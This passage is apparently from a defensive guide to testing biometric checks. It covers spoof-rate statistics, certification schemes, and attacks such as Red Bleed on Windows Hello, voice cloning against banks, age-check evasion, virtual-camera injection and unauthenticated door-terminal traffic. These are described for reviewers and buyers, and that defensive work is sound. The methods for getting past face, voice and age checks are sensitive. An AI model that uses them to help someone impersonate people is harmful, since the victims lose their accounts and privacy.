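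In 2021 another team extended the idea to faces, reporting synthetic images that each matched 17–22% of the people in a test set at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tried the published images on six newer face models and found that they matched at most 0.31%, generally about as well as a random stranger's face. They attributed the earlier results to crowded regions in particular older models, where many people's lists of numbers lay close together. Newer training methods spread these lists further apart. Other researchers tried the idea on voices, and *Alpha-wolves and Alpha-mammals* (2024) extended it to irises by blending stored iris codes, without presenting anything to a scanner.

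Paik and Hwang (2026) showed in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that this attack can still work against good modern face models, which had seemed safe for a few years, when the target uses a commercial face-comparison service that the attacker can also rent. They used the service's scores on their own images to find faces that together matched as many people as possible. Five random faces at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 have about a 0.05% chance of matching a given person. Five of the crafted faces reached 0.44% on an open-source model and 0.14% on Amazon's service, where the queries cost about $100. Across all the tests at this FMR or a stricter one, with 5 to 30 tries, the crafted faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as random ones.

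These chances are small for a phone with one owner, but they grow with the number of people in a gallery. By Paik and Hwang's formula for this case, five random faces would have about a 39% chance of matching someone among 1,000 employees. The crafted faces would have about a 76% chance on Amazon's service and 99% on the open-source model. The experiments used digital images and no live system, and an attacker at the office door would still have to get the faces past the camera and any liveness detection. A firm with such a door should set a stricter threshold than the FMR alone requires, and it has little reason to advertise which service it uses.

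### Running a spoof test

Android's protocol measures SAR in two phases. In the first, testers look for the position in which a fake works best. They start with the fake straight in front of the phone, then move it up, down and to each side in 10-degree steps until the camera can no longer see it. They use the most successful position for the rest of the test. Face models are often more tolerant at steep angles, because people look down at their phones, so a test from straight ahead could miss the weakest angle. Testers repeat the search for each type of fake.

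In the second phase they enrol at least ten people and make at least ten tries against each. If E is the number of people, U the number of tries per person and Sᵢ the number of successes against person i, then

SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E) × 100%.

Android's test protocol counts a type of fake only if it can pass as the owner when liveness detection is off, because testing with poor fakes would make any phone look secure. The protocol also calls for tests on the actual device, since a voice model that does well with several microphones in a silent room may behave differently on a phone with one microphone on a noisy street.

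The result also depends on how failed readings are counted. Suppose testers present a fake 150 times, and the phone accepts it 10 times, rejects it 90 times and fails to get a usable image 50 times. Android leaves out the failed readings, which gives a SAR of 10%. The FIDO Alliance counts them as unsuccessful attacks, which gives 6.7%, because some products respond to a suspected fake by not reading it. The same phone could therefore exceed a 7% limit under Android's rule and meet it under FIDO's.

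Android lists 97 tries per person for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, 385 for 5 points and 9,595 for 1 point. It recommends the 5-point margin, at which a measured rate of 7% would mean a true rate between 2% and 12%. Testing ten people at that margin takes about 32 hours if each try takes 30 seconds.

These numbers come from a formula that assumes an error rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. At a rate of 7%, about 100 independent tries would give a margin of 5 points. But tries against the same person are not fully independent, and 385 tries on each of ten people are weak evidence of the error rate for an eleventh. A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more by enrolling more people than by adding tries per person.

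### What zero successes prove

Suppliers often report that a product stopped every attack, but this result only puts an upper limit on the true success rate of attacks. If that rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit with 95% confidence, p ≈ 3/n. After 150 trials without a success, the rate could still be 2%, which would give an attacker with ten independent tries an 18% chance of at least one success. With 80% confidence, the level that the FIDO Alliance uses for its accuracy tests, the limit is about 1.6/n, or 1.1% for 150 trials.

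This holds only if the trials are independent. If the 150 trials consist of ten tries against each of 15 people, and every try against the same person gives the same result, the test effectively has only 15 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 18%. The correct limit is probably between 2% and 18%, and narrowing it down requires knowing how much the results varied across tries against the same person.

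In October 2026, Burt reported a perfect score for a product that detects injection attacks, in which forged data enters the system behind the camera (*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, 2026). A buyer needs to know the number of trials to interpret such a score. A perfect score in 30 trials would put an upper limit of 10% on the miss rate, and 300 trials would lower that limit to 1%. The limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the laboratory tried.

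### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness detection and reporting the results. It covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to the real sensor. It gives laboratories a common method, while schemes such as FIDO's set the result needed to pass. A buyer who sees only "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" should ask which fakes the laboratory used and how many got through.

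FIDO's scheme for login devices tests both accuracy and resistance to fakes. The laboratory makes 14 types of fake for each of 15 people and tries each fake ten times, so every type gets 150 tries. To meet the 7% limit, a device must accept each type no more than ten times. A device that accepts 10% of one type in the long run would still pass the test for that type about one time in nine. The FIDO Alliance expects suppliers to aim for a rate well below the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck.

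FIDO certificates also come in levels that differ widely. The lowest level allows a SAR of 15%. Its laboratory test needs only 25 people and checks for a false acceptance rate below 1%, while the supplier provides its own evidence for a rate of 1 in 10,000. A level with a plus sign requires at least 245 test subjects, although two fingers of one person can count as two subjects, and the laboratory itself checks the rate of 1 in 10,000. The 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs, just enough for the rule of 3/n to give 1 in 10,000 if none of the pairs match.

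These tests mostly don't cover injection attacks. For products that compare a selfie with an identity document, the FIDO Alliance requires suppliers to describe their defences against injection, and the laboratory checks the description without attacking the product. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection tests. *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* (Liang, 2026) reported that one supplier, ShareID, had obtained separate certifications for the two kinds of test. Independent tests of injection defences are still fairly rare. In September 2026, *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider* (Burt, 2026) counted eight suppliers worldwide that had passed one.

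A certificate may also cover only part of a product. Persona (2026), an identity-checking company, announced a "High" certification under CEN/TS 18099 after an evaluation of its software kit for Android apps. A customer who uses Persona's checks on a website would need separate evidence for those checks.

European rules are starting to require the full set of tests. Companies that provide legally recognised digital signatures in the EU have until the end of 2026 to test their biometric checks against presentation and injection attacks and to measure how accurately those checks match, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). These tests don't show a buyer what her own system will do after a check says yes. FIDO's laboratories switch off limits on the number of tries during testing, so she has to confirm separately that those limits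 work in the finished product. The measured rates also no longer apply if she changes the threshold.

### Whether 7% is strong

In 2018, Google introduced a spoof limit that classed a biometric check as "strong" if no more than 7% of fakes succeeded. Mohan, a security engineer on the project, said most fingerprint systems scored about 7%, which made it a suitable starting point for other kinds of check. He added that the limit might fall as the technology improved. Android's documentation now calls the top class "Class 3 (formerly Strong)", but the limit is still 7%. NIST recommends a rate below 7%, and FIDO uses the 7% limit for its higher levels.

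Some people in the biometrics industry think this is far too lenient. In Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, Frances Zelazny of Anonybit called the rate "very very high" and Jay Meier of FaceTec called the specification "laughably bad". The article said a reasonable limit for strong protection would be closer to 1%. Google replied that manufacturers choose which class to build into their devices, but did not explain why the top class allows 7%. Both critics work for companies that sell biometric products, so they have a commercial interest in making phones' built-in checks look weak.

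They are right about the number, though. With ten independent tries, an attacker has a 52% chance of getting in at least once if the SAR is 7%, and about a 10% chance if it is 1%. Google also chose 7% because it was typical at the time, and a typical result may still be a poor one. The attacker does need both the phone and a good copy of the owner's face or finger, and the phone asks for a PIN after a limited number of failures. That may be enough protection for unlocking a phone, but it is a weak basis for approving a large bank transfer. To support a limit of 1%, a laboratory would need about 300 independent tries without a success, twice as many as FIDO makes with each type of fake.

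## Testing face, voice and age checks with fakes shown to the sensor

A spoof test covers only the fakes somebody thought to make. Designers of infrared face login long assumed that attackers would have no screen that could show infrared video. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) built one for less than $400 and used it to log in through all three makes of Windows Hello camera they tried.

### A matching face and a live person

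A face login has to check that the face matches the enrolment record, because liveness detection alone would admit any living person. It also has to check that a living person is in front of the sensor, because a good photo of the owner can match. A fake has to pass both checks to be accepted. If 90% of one kind of photo match and 5% of those also pass as alive, the spoof acceptance rate is 4.5%.

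Testers learn more if they record the liveness result and the match result separately. When a mask is rejected because it doesn't look enough like the person it imitates, the rejection doesn't show that the liveness check works.

Liveness detection looks for physical signs of a fake or of a live person. A printed photo is flat and doesn't move by itself, and a screen has a pixel grid, a glow and an edge. Some systems also prompt the user to blink or turn their head. Older programs measured features that engineers had chosen, such as skin texture, movement between video frames or the faint colour changes that a pulse causes. Newer programs mostly use neural networks trained on real and fake faces, so the liveness detector is usually another learned check with its own errors. Hu and colleagues note that networks trained only to label faces "real" or "fake" often pick up superficial cues such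 as the edge of a screen. Training them to estimate depth or reflections at each point of the image helps, but their accuracy often drops on data unlike their training examples.

Hardware can supply stronger evidence. Some phones project a pattern of dots and calculate the shape of the face from how the pattern bends. Others time how long light takes to return. Two cameras side by side can also measure depth. Windows Hello used a cheaper method, a camera that detected near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red that people can see. An ordinary screen appears black in that light.

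### The Red Bleed attack

Near-infrared cameras work in the dark and cope well with glasses and glare. *The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025) also lists resistance to fakes as an advantage of near-infrared. That resistance depended partly on a lack of near-infrared video screens, which companies had no reason to sell because people can't see the images.

Hu and colleagues tested Windows Hello on a target with no depth sensor, using the default settings of the time, which relied only on the infrared camera for recognition. They assumed the attacker could reach the victim's laptop, had a few seconds of infrared video of the victim's face and could adapt a screen to show it.

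The team enrolled 22 volunteers from seven countries, in their 20s to 60s, and recorded each with an infrared camera. They then played the recordings to camera modules from HP, Lenovo and Dell, with 20 tries per volunteer on each module, and all 1,320 tries succeeded.

| Fake | Camera module | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still infrared photo | Not specified | Did not reliably unlock it |
| Low-resolution infrared video of one volunteer | Lenovo | 55% |
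| Better infrared video of 22 volunteers | HP, Lenovo and Dell | 100% |
| Generated video, with nine infrared photos of each victim | HP | 97.7% |
| Generated video, with one infrared photo of each victim | HP | 61.25% |

The still photo failed, which shows that Windows Hello had some liveness detection. Hu and colleagues believe Microsoft had added a check for movement after earlier attacks with photos. Video supplied the movement, and the only remaining obstacle was the supposed lack of a screen to show it on.

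Even if we count people instead of tries, an attack that works on less than about 87% of people like these volunteers would be unlikely to succeed on all 22.

An attacker is more likely to have ordinary video of the victim, from social media or an online meeting, so the team used a neural network to turn colour pictures into infrared ones. They trained it on a public database of 725 people, plus nine pairs of matching colour and infrared photos of each volunteer. The generated videos succeeded in 430 of 440 tries (97.7%, although the paper's text also gives 97.93%). All ten failures involved the only white American volunteer, and the team suspects this is because almost everyone in the database is from Asia.

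With one pair of photos per victim, the success rate fell to 61.25%. No whole number of successes in 440 tries gives that percentage, so the team probably ran this test on fewer people. In their experiments, the attacker needed at least one infrared photo of the victim to unlock a laptop, but the team expects that colour photos alone would work with a larger database.

According to Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved*, the security researcher Omer Tsarfati had already suggested in 2021 that software might produce the infrared image from a colour one. That year he got past Windows Hello with an injection attack that imitated a USB camera.

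Red Bleed is the attack behind CVE-2025-26644, the Windows Hello flaw that Microsoft filed under CWE-1039 without publishing the method. The label fits loosely, because CWE-1039 refers to "perturbations" and the attack used a recording of the owner's own face, which needed no distortion to match. The face matcher identified the face correctly, but Windows Hello wrongly accepted a moving infrared picture as proof of a living person. Training the matcher to resist small changes in its input would not have corrected that error.

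### Microsoft's fix and its cost

The attack failed whenever the team turned on "enhanced anti-spoofing", an optional Windows setting that uses the colour camera as well. The modified screen showed nothing useful in visible light, so it could pass the check on only one of the two cameras.

Hu and colleagues confirmed the attack on 25 September 2024 and reported it to Microsoft and the three manufacturers. The manufacturers left the fix to Microsoft, which planned it for June 2025 but released it on 8 April. Since then, according to Microsoft's release note, Windows Hello face login "requires color cameras to see a visible face when signing in". STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-26644* (2025) records that Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", knew of no real attacks and thought attacks were less likely than for other flaws. That assessment seems fair, because the attack requires a special screen, a video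 of the victim and time alone with the laptop.

The fix removed one of the main attractions of infrared login, that it worked in the dark. Microsoft's note describes failures in low light or with a covered lens as a "design change". People who keep a shutter over their webcam for privacy now have to open it to log in with their face. Microsoft has since restored some of the convenience on current versions of Windows 11. According to its *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition*, the laptop brightens its screen to light the user's face when the infrared camera detects a face but the colour camera doesn't. If that isn't enough, the user can log in with a PIN or fingerprint.

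Infopackets' *Windows Hello Gets Less Convenient* reported that some users could still log in in the dark by disabling the colour webcam in the system settings, which returned Windows to its earlier behaviour. That probably brings back the weakness too. A firm that relies on the fix should check whether its staff can disable the webcam, and test a laptop with it disabled.

### What depth sensors and good liveness detection stop

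Hu and colleagues' flat screen would probably not have fooled a real 3D scan, though Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft has broken Windows Hello facial recognition* described the old infrared login as using one. Hu and colleagues say that Apple's Face ID, which projects a pattern onto the face, would block their attack, as would a system that measures depth with two cameras. They didn't test either, but the reasoning is sound because a flat screen doesn't have the depth of a face.

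In 2023 the British consumer group Which? reported that a simpler fake, a printed photo, had unlocked 19 of 48 recent phone models, none of them made by Apple. The makers of the other 29 had evidently found ways to reject a printed photo, which doesn't require depth hardware. In the same year, Google said that face unlock on its Pixel 8 met Android's highest biometric class with an ordinary front camera and better software.

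These defences make an attack harder without ruling it out. A good mask has depth, and an attacker may be able to deceive several sensors at once. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hua-pi, that combined visible, infrared and depth information to get past liveness detection. They judge that it would fail against a system like Windows Hello, which looks for movement, because it used printed infrared photos. Most thieves with a stolen phone would find it far easier to guess the PIN than to carry out either kind of attack.

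### Patterns worn on the face

Other attacks add something to the attacker's own face. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else. One man was identified as the actress Milla Jovovich. The researchers calculated each pattern from the network's weights. Three people tried the frames in front of a real camera, each against two networks. In four of the six cases, the network identified the wearer as the intended person in at least 87% of the images, and in the other two it did so in about 16%.

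In 2019 Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko put a printed sticker on a hat and kept a strong face recognition model from identifying the wearer. This helps someone avoid being matched to a watchlist, but it doesn't unlock a laptop. Other teams used make-up, stickers or a projector.

Hu and colleagues criticize this work because many of the attacks require access to the model or its training data, which an attacker rarely has for a commercial product. They add that the studies often ignored liveness detection, so nobody knows whether the same glasses would have worked on a complete login system.

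The second criticism is right about the evidence, but liveness detection might still not have stopped the glasses. The wearer is a living person with a pulse and a three-dimensional head, so a detector that looks for a flat photo or the edge of a screen would find neither. To reject the wearer, it would have to recognize the pattern on the glasses. In 2023 Xiao Yang and colleagues made 3D-printed pieces that an attacker sticks to the face to fool the matcher and the liveness detector together. They reported successful attacks on three commercial face-recognition services, four commercial anti-spoofing services and two popular phones. So at least some worn attacks can get past liveness detection, even without access to the target model.

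A tester can include fakes shown to the sensor at modest cost. If a login check accepts people wearing patterned glasses, the test should include several pairs, with the liveness detector on and the threshold at its normal setting.

### Photos blended from two people

A blended photo, or morph, goes into the enrolment record. It combines two faces so that both people match it later. The laptop example from the first section shows why this can work. The owner and her colleague were 1.30 apart and scored 0.16 against each other, below the threshold of 0.70. A list of numbers exactly halfway between theirs would score 0.76 with each of them, so both would get in. A real blended photo only approximates that midpoint, and a new picture of either person will differ from the old one, but both people can still score above the threshold.

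Liveness detection can't stop this attack, because each of the two people presents a live face. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! showed that the attack worked outside the laboratory by obtaining a genuine passport with a photo that blended the faces of one of its members and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's head of foreign policy.

Software can look for signs of blending, but detection depends heavily on how the attacker made the picture. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best programs working from a single photo caught up to 100% of blends when they had trained on examples from the same blending software, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. With unfamiliar blending software, they could catch well below 40%. Programs that also had a second, trusted photo of the person were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of blends.

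Taking the enrolment photo under supervision is a more reliable defence. German authorities stopped accepting printed passport photos from applicants in May 2025. An official now takes the picture, or a registered photographer sends it over a secure connection. Laptops and phones normally enrol the owner through their own camera, so the risk is mainly in systems that accept a submitted picture, as an employer might for door passes.

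### Cloned voices on the telephone

Voice login likewise compares a caller's speech with a stored voiceprint, and it may also check for signs that the speech is recorded or synthetic. It has less information to use than a face camera provides, because a telephone line strips out much of the detail in a voice and the caller chooses the microphone. Many banks used one fixed phrase, such as "my voice is my password", which an attacker can play back from a recording. Asking for a random phrase stops simple recordings, but cloning software can speak any sentence in the customer's voice.

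Even before voice cloning was easy, allowing repeated tries was a problem. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons had his non-identical twin try to pass HSBC's voice check by imitating him. It rejected the twin seven times and accepted him on the eighth.

In February 2023 Joseph Cox of *Vice* cloned his own voice with a cheap online service and, after several failures, used the clone and his date of birth to get into his Lloyds Bank account. A month later, a *Guardian* journalist in Australia got into his government benefits account using his customer number and a voice clone made from four minutes of recorded speech. These tests show that the attack is possible but not how often it works, because each involved one person who knew his own details.

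Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested voice checks more systematically in 2023. They altered synthetic speech to remove the traces that fake-voice detectors rely on, while keeping enough of the victim's voice to match. Against the weaker systems, they succeeded up to 99% of the time within six tries. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, a single four-second attack worked about 10% of the time, and the success rate rose to over 40% within 30 seconds. The difference suggests that a buyer can gain a lot of security by choosing a better product. But 40% is a very poor result for a check on a bank account, and voice cloning has improved since then.

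Banks were slow to change. Lloyds told Cox that voice login was optional, that the bank had other layers of security and that it had seen no fraud of this kind. In May 2023 the chairman of the US Senate's banking committee wrote to six large financial companies to ask how they protected voice login. In March 2024 OpenAI, which was developing its own voice-cloning model, recommended that banks phase out voice login. Yet in November 2024 a BBC reporter used a clone of her voice to get through the voice checks at Santander and at Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers.

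The banks' reply is partly convincing, because a voice match at most of them gives access only to balances and recent transactions, and a payment to someone new needs another step. A reviewer should test that claim by listing everything a caller can do after passing the voice check. Balances and transactions can also help a fraudster who then calls the customer and pretends to be the bank.

### When a yes grants an age

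A facial age check estimates a person's age from an image and compares the estimate with a limit. Passing gives the user an attribute such as "over 16". The check doesn't identify the person or match the face to an enrolment record, so an attacker can use any face that looks old enough, including a friend's. An older sister can also pass the check and then hand over the account, which may still be marked "over 16".

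The UK began enforcing age checks for harmful content on 25 July 2025, and within days *PC Gamer* reported that the check on the chat platform Discord had accepted a video game character filmed from a screen. Australia followed on 10 December with a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts.

Internet Matters, a British child-safety charity, surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents for its report *The Online Safety Act*. It found that 46% of children thought age checks were easy to bypass, while 17% thought they were difficult. One mother caught her 12-year-old son using an eyebrow pencil to draw a moustache on his face, and the platform's check put his age at 15 (Euronews, 2026).

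The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for suppliers of such checks, disputes how much this proves. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* points out that the moustache stories came only from focus groups. In the survey, the most common methods were a false date of birth (13% of children), someone else's login (9%), someone else's device (8%) and a virtual private network, which hides the user's location (7%). Typing a false date of birth does not involve fooling a model. The association also notes that 17% of parents had actively helped their child get past a check.

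Its technical defence is weaker. It argues that a drawn moustache shouldn't fool credible liveness detection, and that a system fooled by one would fail certification. That argument works for the video-game character, which isn't alive. But the boy with the eyebrow pencil was alive and in front of the camera, so a liveness detector was correct to accept him. To refuse him, the system would need an age model that ignores facial hair or a separate check for disguises.

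### How much a drawn moustache helps

Drawn facial hair can raise an age estimate, but a moustache may be the wrong kind to use. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) used software to add stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up to photos of children, then ran the photos through seven age-estimation models with an age limit of 13. They counted how many correct refusals each change turned into acceptances.

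| Change to the photo | Correct refusals that became acceptances (average) | Children wrongly accepted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% |
| Drawn stubble | 20.8% | 29% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 19% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 13% |
| Drawn moustache | 2.5% | 12% |

The moustache made no difference overall, because it lowered about as many age estimates as it raised. The models wrongly accepted about one in eight children who wore no disguise, so the British boy might have passed without one.

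Stubble turned 61% of one model's correct refusals into acceptances on two of the three photo collections, while the figure for the most resistant model never exceeded 7.3%. A model's accuracy on unaltered photos was a poor guide to how well it resisted stubble. Two models had almost the same average error on those photos, 3.2 and 3.3 years, but on one collection stubble overturned 7.3% of the first model's correct refusals and 37.3% of the second's. All four changes worked better on girls than on boys.

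The team tested research models on digitally altered pictures, and a real pencil may work better or worse than the digital changes did. Commercial products may be harder to fool than the research models. But the test is easy to repeat, and a buyer could ask a supplier for the same table of results for the supplier's product.

### Errors near the age limit

A child close to the age limit may pass without any trick, because age estimates can be wrong by a year or more. The average error has fallen quickly. In NIST's October 2024 tests, the British supplier Yoti had the lowest error for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. By July 2025, Yoti reported an error of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 in its own tests, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA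 deadline*.

An error of 1.1 years is still large for someone aged 15. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. Their standard deviation σ is then about 1.25 times the average error, or 1.38 years here. The system accepts someone of age a at a threshold T with probability 1 − Φ((T − a)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives this probability for thresholds of 16, the legal limit, and 18.

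| True age | Accepted at a threshold of 16 | Accepted at a threshold of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 14 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 50% | 7% |
| 17 | 77% | 23% |
| 18 | 93% | 50% |

The two-year margin keeps out nearly all 15-year-olds, but it also turns away most 16- and 17-year-olds, who then must prove their age another way. Paravision's *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis*, a supplier's reading of a government trial, recommends a margin of about that size. The best product in the trial had an average error of 1.55 years, so the real figures would be somewhat worse than those in the table.

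Sites for adults often use a wider margin called Challenge 25, which sends anyone who looks under 25 to a further check. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites an average error of 3.08 years from NIST's tests. By the same formula, a 17-year-old would have a 40% chance of passing at a threshold of 18 and about a 2% chance at 25. At 25, about 85% of 21-year-olds would also have to show more evidence.

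Error rates also differ between groups. The final report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial found no significant evidence of systematic disparity across skin tones, but the *Guardian* analysed the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial's *Part D*, on age estimation, also says that some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users and for women and girls near the age limit. A buyer therefore needs each group's error rates at the age limit.

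### What regulators found in Australia

*Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until it gave a result of 16 or over. Repeated tries make it more likely that a child just under the limit will pass. If a 15-year-old has a 23% chance on each try, five independent tries raise it to 73%. Results for the same face are partly related, so the true figure is probably lower.

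Some platforms also invited users who had already said they were 14 or 15 to take a face check. The regulator considers face checks effective for people well above or below the age limit. But it said platforms knew that error rates were higher near 16 and would have expected many of these children to get "a false 16+ outcome", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules says eSafety*. The children's own statements were better evidence of their age than the face estimates. A fixed rule that a face estimate alone cannot override a user's statement that she is under 16 could have prevented these errors from granting access.

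The communications minister, Anika Wells, told reporters that the unlimited tries amounted to "taking the mickey", according to SBS. The regulator opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The suppliers' association agrees with much of the criticism. Its list of good practice includes limiting retries, rechecking existing accounts and monitoring for behaviour that suggests the user is a child.

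The rules still had some effect. In the regulator's survey of 898 parents, the share whose child had a social media account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But among parents whose child still had one, 66.8% said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age. In August 2026, Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reported that half of the children in the regulator's longer evaluation had not encountered an age check.

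## Testing whether forged images, records or models can reach the check

Engineers who run spoof tests assume that the picture came through the real camera, that the enrolment record is the owner's and that the model is the one they trained. If an attacker can change any of these, better accuracy won't help. In the notation of the first section, x is the picture, f is the model, e is the enrolment record and t is the threshold. Someone who holds up a photo can influence x only through the lens, but someone who sends data from behind the lens can set every pixel. Anyone who can write to the right file can replace e with a list computed from his own face, and even a perfect model would then match him to it. An attacker who supplies the model can change f, and one who can alter the settings file or network message that contains t can change the threshold.

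A reviewer can test these points in order, from the camera to the lock. At each one, she uses a test account, tries to substitute her own image, record or model, and notes which control, if any, stops her.

### Photos turned into video in Hangzhou

In October and November 2026, Chinese media reported a case from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court in which injected video had fooled a shopping platform's face check. Two people, whom the reports call only Zhang and Wang, obtained phone numbers, profile photos and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used face-swapping software to turn the photos into videos of the victims nodding and blinking, as face checks often require. They then installed a virtual camera, an app that takes the place of a phone's real camera, so the platform received the video when it asked for a picture of the user.

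According to a China National Radio report, *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026), the pair logged in to the victims' shopping accounts and sold the delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents. They also charged other people for fraudulent real-name verification. The court ruled at first instance that they had violated many people's rights over their personal information and harmed the public interest. The coverage doesn't give the number of accounts or failed attempts, so the case shows that criminals use this attack but not how often it works.

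The liveness check had little evidence of forgery to detect. The video had no pixel grid or paper edge, because nobody had filmed a screen or a print, and the face made the right movements. Xiaohan Zhang, a researcher at Fudan University, told 马 and colleagues that generated video can now also imitate the reflections of the coloured light that some apps flash at the user. An employee of a large bank described further checks on the bank's side for image noise, consistent lighting, texture and depth. These checks make the attack harder, but injection also makes adversarial examples more practical, because no camera blurs the attacker's fine adjustments.

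Interviewed by 崔 (2026) in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*, Wei Jiaqi of the Chinese company Tianyi Security Technology recommended verifying the device, detecting injected video, analysing physiological signs of life, requiring other authentication factors and watching for unusual account behaviour. He wanted testers to use the newest video generators and unfamiliar combinations of attacks as well as known samples. The Fudan researcher advised users to turn on a second factor where an app offers one. This is good advice, but only the platform can require a second factor, and Wei warned against simply shifting the risk to ordinary users.

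Finance apps may be no better protected. In early November 2026 the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo released *The Glass Perimeter*, a talk on the eight months they spent attacking eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric toolkits for Android. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) reports that at least one technique worked against every app and every toolkit. By that measure, an app that resisted nearly every technique would count the same as one that resisted none. Laskov doesn't describe the techniques, so it is unclear how many of them need a modified phone. Thirteen failures out of thirteen is still a bad result, and a buyer should ask for an injection test of the finished app as well as a certificate for the toolkit inside it.

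### Proving that a picture came from the camera

Microsoft responded to Omer Tsarfati's 2021 fake USB camera with a setting that lets administrators restrict external cameras, according to *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a series of Insinuator posts by researchers at the German security firm ERNW.

A stronger control is to authenticate the sensor. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes a mode of Windows Hello that does this for fingerprints and protects the path from the camera for faces. The factory puts a certificate in each fingerprint sensor, and Windows checks it before opening a secure session, so a fake sensor should be unable to open one. The sensor also matches the fingerprints itself. For faces, a layer of software beneath Windows reserves an area of memory that the camera can write to and only protected processes can use. The face matcher is one of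 those processes and runs isolated from the rest of Windows.

This protection depends on the hardware. Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security* says the mode doesn't support external face-login cameras, and Petri's *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access* notes that some devices don't support it at all. The accounting firm can deal with this by buying laptops that support the mode and checking that it is on.

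A bank can't choose its customers' phones, and the person holding the phone may be the attacker, so the usual control is attestation. A chip in the phone holds a private key that the owner can't read. When the bank's app requests it, the phone signs a statement about its operating system and the app, together with a random number from the bank's server so that nobody can reuse an old statement. Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest work roughly this way.

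Attestation makes injection harder, but it verifies software and does not show where each video frame came from. A flaw in the operating system may let someone replace the frames while the attestation stays valid. People have also extracted keys from genuine Android phones and used them to make modified phones pass attestation. Google counters this by revoking the keys. The Fudan researcher said that low-end phones and jailbroken phones (those whose owners have removed the maker's restrictions) can't guarantee that nobody has altered the data. He also said that servers lack the resources to examine every request in depth.

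If the bank rejects every phone that fails attestation, some honest customers with old phones lose access. If it sends them to a website that accepts any webcam, attackers will use the website too, so the reviewer should also run the injection test there. Even when attestation works perfectly, an attacker can point an unmodified phone at a screen playing a forged video. That video has to pass through a real lens, so the spoof acceptance rate from ordinary testing applies again.

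### Door terminals with unprotected links

In a door system, the picture, the enrolment records and the decision may all travel over a network. In 2020 the security company Trend Micro examined four face-recognition terminals, from ZKTeco, Hikvision, Telpo and Megvii. None of the attacks in its paper *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* relied on a face-matching error.

ZKTeco's terminal sent unencrypted messages to the server, which identified the terminal only by a fixed secret attached to each message. Anyone who could read the network traffic could copy the secret, which still worked two weeks later. The researchers used it to enrol a new user with a photo of their choice and to make a user an administrator. The server then passed the changes on to every connected terminal.

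The self-hosted version of the Megvii system identified a terminal by its hardware address, which isn't secret. The researchers posed as a terminal and sent the server a photo of a registered user along with a setting that turned off liveness detection. The server replied that the door could open. An attacker could have found such a photo on social media and opened the door from elsewhere on the network.

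Anyone with the serial number on the back of Telpo's terminal could get the administrator's password from Telpo's cloud service. Every terminal on the same account shared that password. An administrator could add users or switch off liveness detection. Hikvision's terminal used an undocumented format, but Trend Micro could still extract users' details and face pictures from its traffic.

Trend Micro advised customers to put the terminals on an isolated network, allow connections only from approved devices, and deal with exposed ports and visible serial numbers. Isolation helps less if someone can take the terminal off the wall and use its cable. Encrypting the connection and having the terminal and server authenticate each other with certificates would have stopped the ZKTeco and Megvii attacks, unless the attacker could extract the terminal's key. The server should set the threshold and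 the liveness rules itself and ignore any values sent with a picture.

These findings date from 2020 and may not apply to current software, but in June 2024 Kaspersky reported 24 vulnerabilities in a ZKTeco terminal, including some that let an attacker add people to its database. A reviewer can test the installed version by recording its traffic, checking whether she can read it, and resending an old message to see whether the server accepts it.

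### Swapping face records in Windows Hello

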